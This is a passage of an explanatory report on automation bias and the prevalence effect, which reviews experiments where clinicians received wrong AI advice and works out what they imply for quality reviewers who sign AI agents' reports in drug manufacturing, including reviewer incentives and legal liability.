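A lack of adequate written procedures is also a frequent problem in warning letters. It appeared in 71% of citations, Eric Plummer of the consultancy ProPharma told a webinar, according to RAPS. AI may make this problem harder to detect. A firm with no cleaning procedure can now generate a plausible one in minutes, so the inspector has to judge whether the procedure suits the equipment and whether anyone follows it, which takes longer than noticing that a procedure is missing.

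Nor can anyone turn the citations into a rate of empty reviews. FDA does not pick plants at random. It gives priority to those it considers riskier, and it publishes no count of the reviews that its inspectors examined and found sound. Suppose that 100 of a country's 1,000 drug plants have reviewers who sign without checking. Inspectors visit 200 plants, and because they choose by risk, these include 60 of the 100. The number of cases they report depends on how often they can prove what happened:

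| | Proof in half the cases | Proof in a tenth of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plants inspected | 200 | 200 |
| Inspected plants with empty reviews | 60 | 60 |
| Plants cited for them | 30 | 6 |
| Share of inspected plants cited | 15% | 3% |
| True share of all plants | 10% | 10% |

The citation rate could be higher or lower than the true rate, and a reader who saw only the 15% or the 3% could not tell which. If the citation rate rose from one year to the next, reviewers might have become more careless, or inspectors might have started asking better questions.

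Inspectors are probably least likely to be able to prove the kind of failure that matters most with AI, which is an inadequate review that the reviewer believes was real. They caught Jaloma's microbiologist through an admission and discovered the missing rats through a conflict between two documents. But a quality reviewer might open an AI agent's report on the high tablet yield, scroll to the end and sign. If the report names the wrong cause but doesn't contradict any other record, an inspector has no false entry to find. The reviewer also has nothing to admit, because they sincerely believe they reviewed the report.

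## Experiments in which specialists are given wrong AI advice

Inspectors can rarely tell whether a sincere review would have caught a mistake, but researchers can test this in experiments. They give specialists cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is wrong on some of them, and count how often the specialists follow the wrong advice. Some researchers plant the wrong advice. Others use mistakes made by a real model, which are more realistic but tend to fall on cases that people also find hard.

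### Throat biopsies

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) tested pathologists in conditions close to those of signing a biopsy report. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals, some newly certified and some specialists in head and neck disease, diagnosed 115 biopsies of the larynx. Each read every slide twice, once alone and once with an AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The possible diagnoses were normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that can turn into cancer) and invasive carcinoma. The AI gave a diagnosis, a confidence score labeled high or low, and a heat map of the areas it based the diagnosis on. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice.

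Carcinoma was present on 39 of the slides, so the eight pathologists had 312 chances in each round to find it. They missed it about 54 times when reading alone and 35 times with the AI.

The AI missed 6 of the 39 carcinomas, which gave the pathologists a total of 48 chances to catch a mistake. They caught 29, or 60%. When the AI was right, they still missed about 6% of the carcinomas. They called these high-grade dysplasia, usually even though the AI's correct advice had a high confidence score.

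Of the 19 carcinomas that both the AI and the pathologist missed, the pathologist had found only 5 when reading alone. The other 14 seem to have been too hard for that pathologist with or without help. So the AI probably caused about five missed cancers, while the total number of misses fell by about 19. These are small numbers from eight people and six difficult slides, but they show why a count of errors that a person and an AI share is a poor measure of automation bias, since some of those errors would have happened anyway.

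### Tumor cells and a ten-second countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) chose a task in which a small shift in judgment can change a patient's treatment. Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates the share of tumor cells in a sample. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. If the true share is below 25% but the pathologist estimates that it is higher, the test may miss a mutation and the physician may trust the result.

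The 28 participants were pathologists, residents and other pathology staff. They first estimated the share on 20 images by themselves, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the others.

With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results at the 25% limit were less favorable. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants switched from the correct side of the limit to the wrong side, matching the AI's estimate. In 29, they switched from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the AI's estimate.

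Average accuracy can improve while decisions get worse. Suppose the true share is 24%, the pathologist's first estimate is 16% and the AI's is 36%. If the pathologist settles on 26%, the error shrinks from 8 points to 2, but the sample is now on the wrong side of the limit. Rosbach and colleagues measure how far people move toward the AI as follows:

weight on the AI = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

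In this example the weight is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5, which is close to the average in the experiment.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 estimates), similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine. But the 560 include the many estimates where the AI was on the right side of the limit or the participant had started on the wrong side, so the rate must have been higher among people who were right and saw wrong advice. On the other hand, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Nobody did the second round without AI, and a pathologist who says 24% one day may say 27% two weeks later for no particular reason.

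### Mammograms and X-rays

The best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from an AI, but the researchers had made them up. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

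| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers may have come close to rubber-stamping. They departed from correct suggestions 20.3% of the time and replaced wrong ones with the correct rating 19.8% of the time. They probably also rejected a few other wrong suggestions but then chose another wrong rating. The very experienced readers did clearly better, although they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without advice.

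In a more recent experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers went through 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen cases with unusually many AI errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms.

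The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. They looked at these cancers less often and for less time than when they read alone. The AI had only left the areas unmarked, as an agent might leave an entry in a batch record unflagged.

In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers with an AI model. The model had performed well on its development images but was right on only 12 of 21 hospital examinations. Each participant judged three examinations of arms, wrists or hands before and after seeing the AI's heat map and diagnosis. The feedback helped when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, and it did not help the students on examinations with a fracture or other abnormality. All groups reported less trust in the AI by the end.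 Because each participant judged only three examinations, the experiment gives little information about individual readers.

### Diagnoses and drafts from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, and an agent that writes investigation reports would do the same. In a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the model's own recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

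The trial report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives average reasoning scores of 84.9% for the physicians with unaltered advice and 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If these averages cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, then the second group was right on about 62% of the three with flawed advice. That is much better than the radiologists did with wrong BI-RADS suggestions, perhaps because physicians can check a written case against what they know and some never opened the advice.

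The course did not prevent the harm. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The trial also had no group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated study that did make this comparison, in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below what they achieved unaided.

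The task most like approving an AI draft comes from primary care. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians could edit each reply before sending it, and 4 of the 18 replies contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies that 25% to 35% caught them. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

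Checking drafts can work far better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room knows what the note should say, and garbled words are easy to see. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A quality reviewer who trusts an agent's plausible report might have trusted a colleague's just as readily.

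### When the help outweighs the harm

To tell whether people are better off with an AI that is sometimes wrong, researchers need to count both the errors it helps them correct and the errors it leads them into. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to do this. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing the answer of a language model with the passages it cited. The model made its own errors. The counts from the 736 decisions work out as follows:

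| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterward | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |
| Change | +104 | −17 |

Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physicians were initially right and the AI's advice was wrong, they abandoned the correct answer 17 times (35%). Accuracy rose despite this high rate because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong, and the physicians had made many errors that it could correct.

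The balance depends on *e*, the share of cases the AI gets wrong. Let *g* be the average gain in accuracy on cases where the AI is right and *l* the average loss where it is wrong:

change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*

Here *g* is 104 / 644, or 16.1 percentage points, and *l* is 17 / 92, or 18.5 points. With *e* at 12.5%, the gain is 11.8 points. It falls to zero when *e* equals *g* / (*g* + *l*), or about 47%. If physicians kept reacting the same way, this AI could be wrong almost half the time before it did more harm than good.

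They would probably not keep reacting in the same way. The radiographers who used a poor model trusted it less by the end of a short session, and physicians whose AI was wrong on half the questions would presumably learn to ignore it. The 47% figure also depends on counting every error as equally bad. If a new error does ten times as much harm as correcting one does good, the AI does net harm once it is wrong more than 8% of the time, and the tool in this experiment would already be doing net harm. At the tool's actual error rate, gains and losses cancel when a new error does about six times as much harm as correcting one does good.

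The effect also depends on the reviewer's starting skill. Suppose a quality reviewer working alone judges 95% of deviations correctly and responds to an AI's advice as these physicians did. When the AI is right, the reviewer gains only about 3 percentage points, because there are few errors to correct. When it is wrong, the reviewer loses about 34 points, because nearly all the answers were correct to begin with. The advice would then do more harm than good if the AI were wrong more than about 9% of the time. A tool that helps weak reviewers can therefore harm strong ones, although a reviewer this good might resist bad advice better than the physicians did.

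The physicians with AI were also less accurate than the AI alone, which was right on 87.5% of the decisions. The laboratory staff who looked for swapped blood samples also did worse than the AI alone. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. People in these experiments rejected too much correct advice as well as accepting too much wrong advice.

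Still, the physicians' judgment in the skin experiment had some value as a check. If each physician's final agreement with the AI counts as a signature, the error rate fell by about a quarter, from 12.5% of all the AI's answers to at most 9.6% of the signed ones. However, the physicians also rejected about 10% of the AI's right answers.

AI seems to do more good than harm in real breast screening, where its errors are much less common than in these tests. Sánchez summarizes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and the image-reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that readers missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The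 trial measured the whole screening process, so it can't show how often radiologists caught AI errors. But its results are a strong reason not to infer from the planted-error experiments that AI makes specialists worse overall.

### Experience, time, confidence and order

More experienced people usually resisted wrong advice better. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. On the throat biopsies, a specialist who accepted the AI's mistake called a carcinoma high-grade dysplasia, which is at least a serious diagnosis, whereas less experienced pathologists accepted low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. In a further analysis of the tumor cell experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that people with more experience relied less on the AI. But the breast-screening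 readers with a median of 14 years' experience still missed many more cancers when the AI failed to mark them, and in the blood sample experiment years of experience made no difference. A firm therefore can't assume that a senior signatory will resist wrong advice.

Time pressure had a less obvious effect. Participants moved to the wrong side of the 25% limit equally often with and without the ten-second countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, though with so few cases the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Their average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all the images, the average weight they put on the AI was 0.55 with the countdown, up from 0.49 without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens they have to get through, not from a countdown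 on each one. Quality reviewers with forty records to sign are under the same kind of pressure.

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the AI is. In the biopsy experiment, all six carcinomas that the AI missed had a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists followed the AI anyway, even though they had received a written guide and a video tutorial. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence cases. A firm could go further and have the software withhold its answer in such cases, so that the reviewer has no AI answer to follow.

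Rosbach and colleagues found that participants who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but higher confidence while working with the AI went with more reliance on it. A signatory's confidence in an agent's report is therefore a poor guide, because it may come from the answer the agent has already supplied.

Citations had a similarly mixed effect in the skin experiment. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the AI's correct answer in 77% of cases when they judged that at least one cited passage supported it, and in 34% when they judged that none did. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases if a passage seemed to support the AI's answer, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

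Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage can be on the right topic without proving the claim. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so they may have rated them generously because they already found the answer convincing, rather than being convinced by the passages. An agent's report on the high tablet yield could similarly cite a genuine equipment log that does not establish the cause, so the reviewer would have to check both that the log exists and what it proves.

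The physicians in the skin experiment reached their own conclusions before seeing the AI's, which might have given them some protection, but they still gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. People seem to change their minds less often on images. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents rated 223 breasts alone. Four weeks later, they saw their own ratings next to a real AI's output and changed only 9.7% of them. They then recognized 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. These residents saw no planted errors, so their low rate of change is not directly comparable with the radiologists' response to wrong suggestions.

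Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomized trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) describes. Physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. An overall score does not show which order protects people better when the AI is wrong. In a drug plant, judging first would also take most of the labor that the agent was supposed to save, because a quality reviewer would have to work out why the yield was high before opening the agent's report.

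### From clinicians to quality reviewers

The experiments allow a rough comparison of how often people reached the right answer when the AI was wrong:

| Task | How often the AI was wrong | Right answers despite the wrong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Throat biopsies | 6 of 39 carcinomas, its own errors | 60% |
| Questions on skin disease | 12.5% of decisions, its own errors | 34% |
| Mammogram ratings | 12 of 40, planted | 20% to 46% |
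| Cancers the AI did not mark | 28 of 60 cases, including false alarms, selected by researchers | 39% |
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18, planted | 25% to 35% |

In four of the five tasks, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. These figures are not estimates for routine work. The AI was wrong far more often than a tool that a laboratory had properly tested would be, and people search differently for things they rarely find. No patient depended on the answers and nobody was liable for them, which may have made the participants less careful. They also knew researchers were studying their use of AI, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. The experiments do not show which of these influences is strongest.

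The sessions were also short. A person who works with an AI for months may learn its weaknesses, or may lose some of their own skill. Sánchez cites a study of 19 Polish endoscopists. After their centers introduced AI, their rate of finding precancerous growths in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so other changes may explain the drop.

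The participants in all these experiments were clinicians, imaging or pathology staff, or students. None was a quality reviewer deciding whether to approve a batch record or a deviation investigation. The physicians who edited replies to patients had the most similar task, because they had to decide whether to send a finished text under their name. If quality reviewers caught errors at the same rate as these physicians, and an agent wrote 50 wrong investigation reports, the reviewers would approve 33 to 38 of them.

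The number would probably differ for quality reviewers. They can take hours over a report, ask the operator what happened and refuse to sign until they get an answer, whereas the participants in the experiments mostly had a minute or two and nobody to ask. But the pathologists could see the whole slide and the radiologists the whole mammogram, while a quality reviewer may have only the agent's report.

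## Why reviewers miss more errors as errors become rarer

In most of the experiments that included wrong AI advice, the AI was wrong in more than a tenth of cases. A good AI agent would be wrong less often, and its reviewers might catch a smaller share of its mistakes. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

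### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005. They asked untrained people to look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

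Specialists at work are harder to test, because nobody knows which cases they got wrong. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) solved this by slipping 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a test.

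| | Routine screening | Test session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in routine screening (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%). In the test session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were possible to see. But the two settings differed in more than how common cancers were, and only one radiologist read each inserted case in routine screening. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that rarity might explain perhaps half of the cancers that screening programs miss.

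Evans and another team had already found the effect in cytologists who read cervical smears. The cytologists judged photographs of cells, with either half or only 2% to 5% of the cells abnormal. When abnormal cells were rare, the share that the cytologists missed rose from 17% to 30% in a Boston group and from 27% to 42% in a South Wales group. The second reader who rescreens a tenth of the negative slides has an even harder task, because the first reader has already removed most of the abnormal slides.

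Not every study of experts finds the effect. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, showed lung scans to ten radiologists and ten novices for up to one second each. Any scan could contain one of three kinds of lesion:

| Lesion | Share of scans | Missed by novices | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pocket, usually harmless | 40% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
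| Hazy nodule, sometimes early cancer | 8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The radiologists missed the rare, serious lesions less often than the common, harmless one. Nakashima and colleagues think knowing how serious a lesion is may offset its rarity. However, the task was easy, and half of the scans contained some kind of lesion, so the radiologists never got used to finding nothing, whereas a quality reviewer whose AI agent is nearly always right would.

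### Higher thresholds, shorter searches and slips

A person may miss a rare target because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. It uses the catch rate *c* and the share *f* of good items that the person wrongly rejects:

sensitivity = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

threshold = −½ × [z(*c*) + z(*f*)]

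The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If only the threshold rises, the reviewer catches fewer errors but also rejects fewer good items.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose substantially, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results were never published.

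It can be reasonable for reviewers to set a higher threshold for rejecting records when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer of 10,000 records catches 840 of 1,000 errors and rejects 4% of the good records. About 70% of the rejections are then justified. If there are only 100 errors, and the reviewer catches 70 and still rejects 4% of the good records, only 15% of the rejections are justified. Colleagues who keep getting good work back will complain, and the reviewer may start to give doubtful records the benefit of the doubt.

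People also stop searching sooner. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target. The mammography results also suggest that a higher threshold was not the only cause. If the radiologists had remained equally able to tell cancers from normal scans, a threshold high enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The rest of the increase could reflect shorter searches, other differences between the clinic and the test, or chance.

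Some misses may be slips of the hand. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without that key missed 10% of common targets and 31% of rare ones. Those who had it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had noticed many of the rare targets just after answering "absent" out of habit. But these participants took less than three seconds per picture, and Kunar cites several later experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often after researchers had removed such slips. A quality reviewer who signs forty records in a row might make a few of these slips. A short period for withdrawing signatures would help with those, but not with errors the reviewer never saw.

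The effect also depends on whether people find out if their answers were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when participants received feedback after every answer, since a long run of correct "absent" answers confirms that targets are rare. In one set of experiments they review, neither experts nor novices looking for cancerous blood cells shifted their threshold significantly without feedback. Quality reviewers seldom find out whether an approval was right, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. But the radiologists in the mammography study also got little immediate feedback, and they still missed many more cancers in routine work.

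The opposite can happen in some tasks when people get no feedback. As clear examples of a category become rare, people begin to include milder ones. A reviewer who no longer sees serious errors might send records back over their wording, which would look strict but wouldn't catch more of the errors that matter.

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several methods that failed, including showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, making them wait before answering, and recording them on video. In their own experiments, the researchers added extra targets that they knew about, much like seeded errors. This helped, but mainly for targets that resembled the added ones.

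### How many errors escape

The number of errors that get past review depends on three quantities:

escaped errors = number of items × error rate × miss rate

With 10,000 records and the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, the results are:

| Records with an error | Errors | Miss rate | Errors that escape | Errors caught | Reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 | 4,650 | 2 |
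| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 840 | 12 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 | 143 |

These miss rates come from people searching pictures for tools, so they only illustrate what might happen with documents. A quality reviewer has to follow an argument, compare figures across pages and notice what is missing. It is also unclear whether the error rate per record or per entry would matter. If one batch record in ten contains a single wrong entry, and each record has 200 entries, only one entry in 2,000 is wrong.

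Suppose an AI agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% across 10,000 records. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers now miss 30% of the errors instead of 16%. The number of errors that escape still falls from 160 to 30, so the records are safer to rely on, but it would have fallen to 16 if the miss rate hadn't risen. Even with no review, only 100 of the better agent's errors would have escaped, fewer than the 160 that escaped review before.

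The signature has become less useful for detecting errors. Reviewers now catch 70% of errors instead of 84%, and each catch takes about 143 reviews instead of 12. If a review takes 15 minutes, the firm pays for about 36 hours of work per error caught, up from three. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the same point about AI output in general: people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so more accurate output can cost more to verify. Thirty-six hours of review is worth paying for if it stops tablets of the wrong strength from being sent out, but not if it only corrects a misspelled equipment name.

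Reviewers may also decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organizations may have to spend more to keep people vigilant as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each record that turns out to be correct. A careful check catches 70% of errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at $5. If 10% of the records are wrong, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 7 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $71 to make the effort worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, checking raises the chance by 0.7 points, and the bonus must be at least $714.

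Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that, under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final work, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their proof assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort. Reviewers who care about patients have another reason to check, but they still see little evidence that checking achieves anything.

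### When fewer errors do not mean less harm

The number of escaped errors falls only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. This happened in the visual search results, but people who trust an AI too much may nearly stop checking. If the agent's error rate halves from 10% to 5% and its reviewers then approve everything, 500 errors escape instead of 160.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, found a similar result in a mathematical model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. If the workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their total performance. If they overrate it, they may withdraw so much effort that, over some range of AI ability, a better AI lowers total performance. The model doesn't estimate how often this happens.

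Rarity and over-reliance can also reinforce each other. Kunar describes an experiment in which wrong computer marks did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common. In Kunar's own experiment with rare targets, people missed fewer of them when they searched each mammogram before seeing the computer's marks. But another group, who could choose whether to see the marks, chose to see them only 34% of the time.

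A firm may also respond to a better agent by giving it more work. If the agent with a 1% error rate writes 60,000 records instead of 10,000, and reviewers still miss 30% of the errors, 180 errors get past review, more than the 160 before the agent improved. The firm also has more correct records, but patients may be exposed to more errors in total.

Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful. Suppose 10 of the original 1,000 errors are dangerous, such as a miscalculated tablet strength, and the improved agent makes 900 fewer harmless errors but still makes all 10 dangerous ones. The total number of missed errors falls from 160 to 30. But if the miss rate for dangerous errors rises from 16% to 30%, as it does for errors overall, the expected number of dangerous errors missed rises from 1.6 to 3.

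How often reviewers miss a particular kind of error may depend on how rare that kind is, not just on how rare errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects dates in an agent's reports may therefore still miss the one report that names the wrong ingredient.

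Knowing that an error is serious might counteract this effect, as it may have done for the radiologists who rarely missed cancer in the lung scans. In other searches, however, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards helped people find rare targets, but that how often a target appeared had a stronger influence.

Errors that share a cause are more likely to escape review together. Suppose all 100 of the better agent's errors come from misreading the same type of weighing record. If each error had an independent 30% chance of escaping, reviewers would almost certainly catch some, and could then trace the cause and find the rest. But if the misreading looks plausible, a reviewer who accepts it once will probably accept it every time. In the extreme case, there is a 30% chance that all 100 errors escape and a 70% chance that none do. The average is still 30 escaped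 errors, but the worst outcome could affect every batch of a product.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors, which limits what a second signature adds. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% do when they miss the same ones. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. The majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting makes a group worse when most of its members are likely to be wrong.

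Two reviewers in a drug plant do not normally vote, because either can refuse to sign. Adding a second reviewer should therefore not make matters worse in this way. Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether having two people search reduces the prevalence effect.

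## Whether being held responsible makes people check

A quality reviewer who must read 143 records to catch one error has little reason to read them carefully, unless missing it could end their career. Drug and laboratory law relies partly on this fear by putting a name on each approval, so that a particular person could face consequences if the approval was wrong.

The best argument for having a person sign AI work is that a signer who could lose a license or be prosecuted will either check the work or refuse to sign. Refusing may do more good, because checking a report improves only that report. If the head of quality won't sign an AI agent's investigation reports until the firm has validated the agent, every later report benefits.

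### What a signatory can lose

The broadest American rule on personal liability comes from *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about rodents in a food warehouse. Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and wrote to him. The company's vice president for legal affairs told Park that the local manager was dealing with the problem, and Park later testified that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Inspectors still found signs of rodents in March 1972. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and he was fined $50 for each. An appeals court overturned the conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it.

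Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or Park doctrine, prosecutors must prove that an executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation or correct it promptly, and that the executive failed to do so. They do not have to prove that the executive took part in the violation or knew about it. In the case that gave the doctrine its name, Park said he had relied on "dependable subordinates". But FDA had warned him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use that warning against him.

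In 2015, a federal judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months each in prison after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that either knew the eggs were contaminated. The statute they were convicted under also covers drugs, and a first offense can bring up to a year in prison. Prosecutions like theirs are rare.

Park was liable because of his authority, though he had not signed anything. A chief executive who buys an AI agent and assigns one overworked reviewer to it could therefore be liable along with the reviewer's boss. However, the Court wrote that the law does not require what is "objectively impossible", and defendants may argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. A head of quality who could have refused to approve an AI-written procedure would find that hard to argue.

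European law deals with Qualified Persons more directly. Directive 2001/83/EC requires member states to use administrative measures or a professional code of conduct to make sure that Qualified Persons fulfill their duties. A state may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Criminal liability depends on national law.

The main threat to a CLIA laboratory director is a ban. If CMS revokes a laboratory's certificate, its owner and operator may not own or operate any laboratory for two years, and the regulations can count the director as an operator. CLIA's criminal penalties apply only to intentional violations, so a careless director has less to fear from prosecutors than a drug executive does.

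### When a threat is worth a check

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let *A* be the chance that the AI is right and *H* the chance that the person is right after making the effort. The person gains *r* for a correct answer and loses *p* for a wrong one, and the effort costs *k*. Someone who cares only about these payoffs will accept the AI's answer whenever:

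*A* ≥ *H* − *k* / (*r* + *p*)

People may accept an AI's answer to avoid effort, even when they know they would do better themselves. A larger penalty makes this less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some evidence that effort matters, from an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

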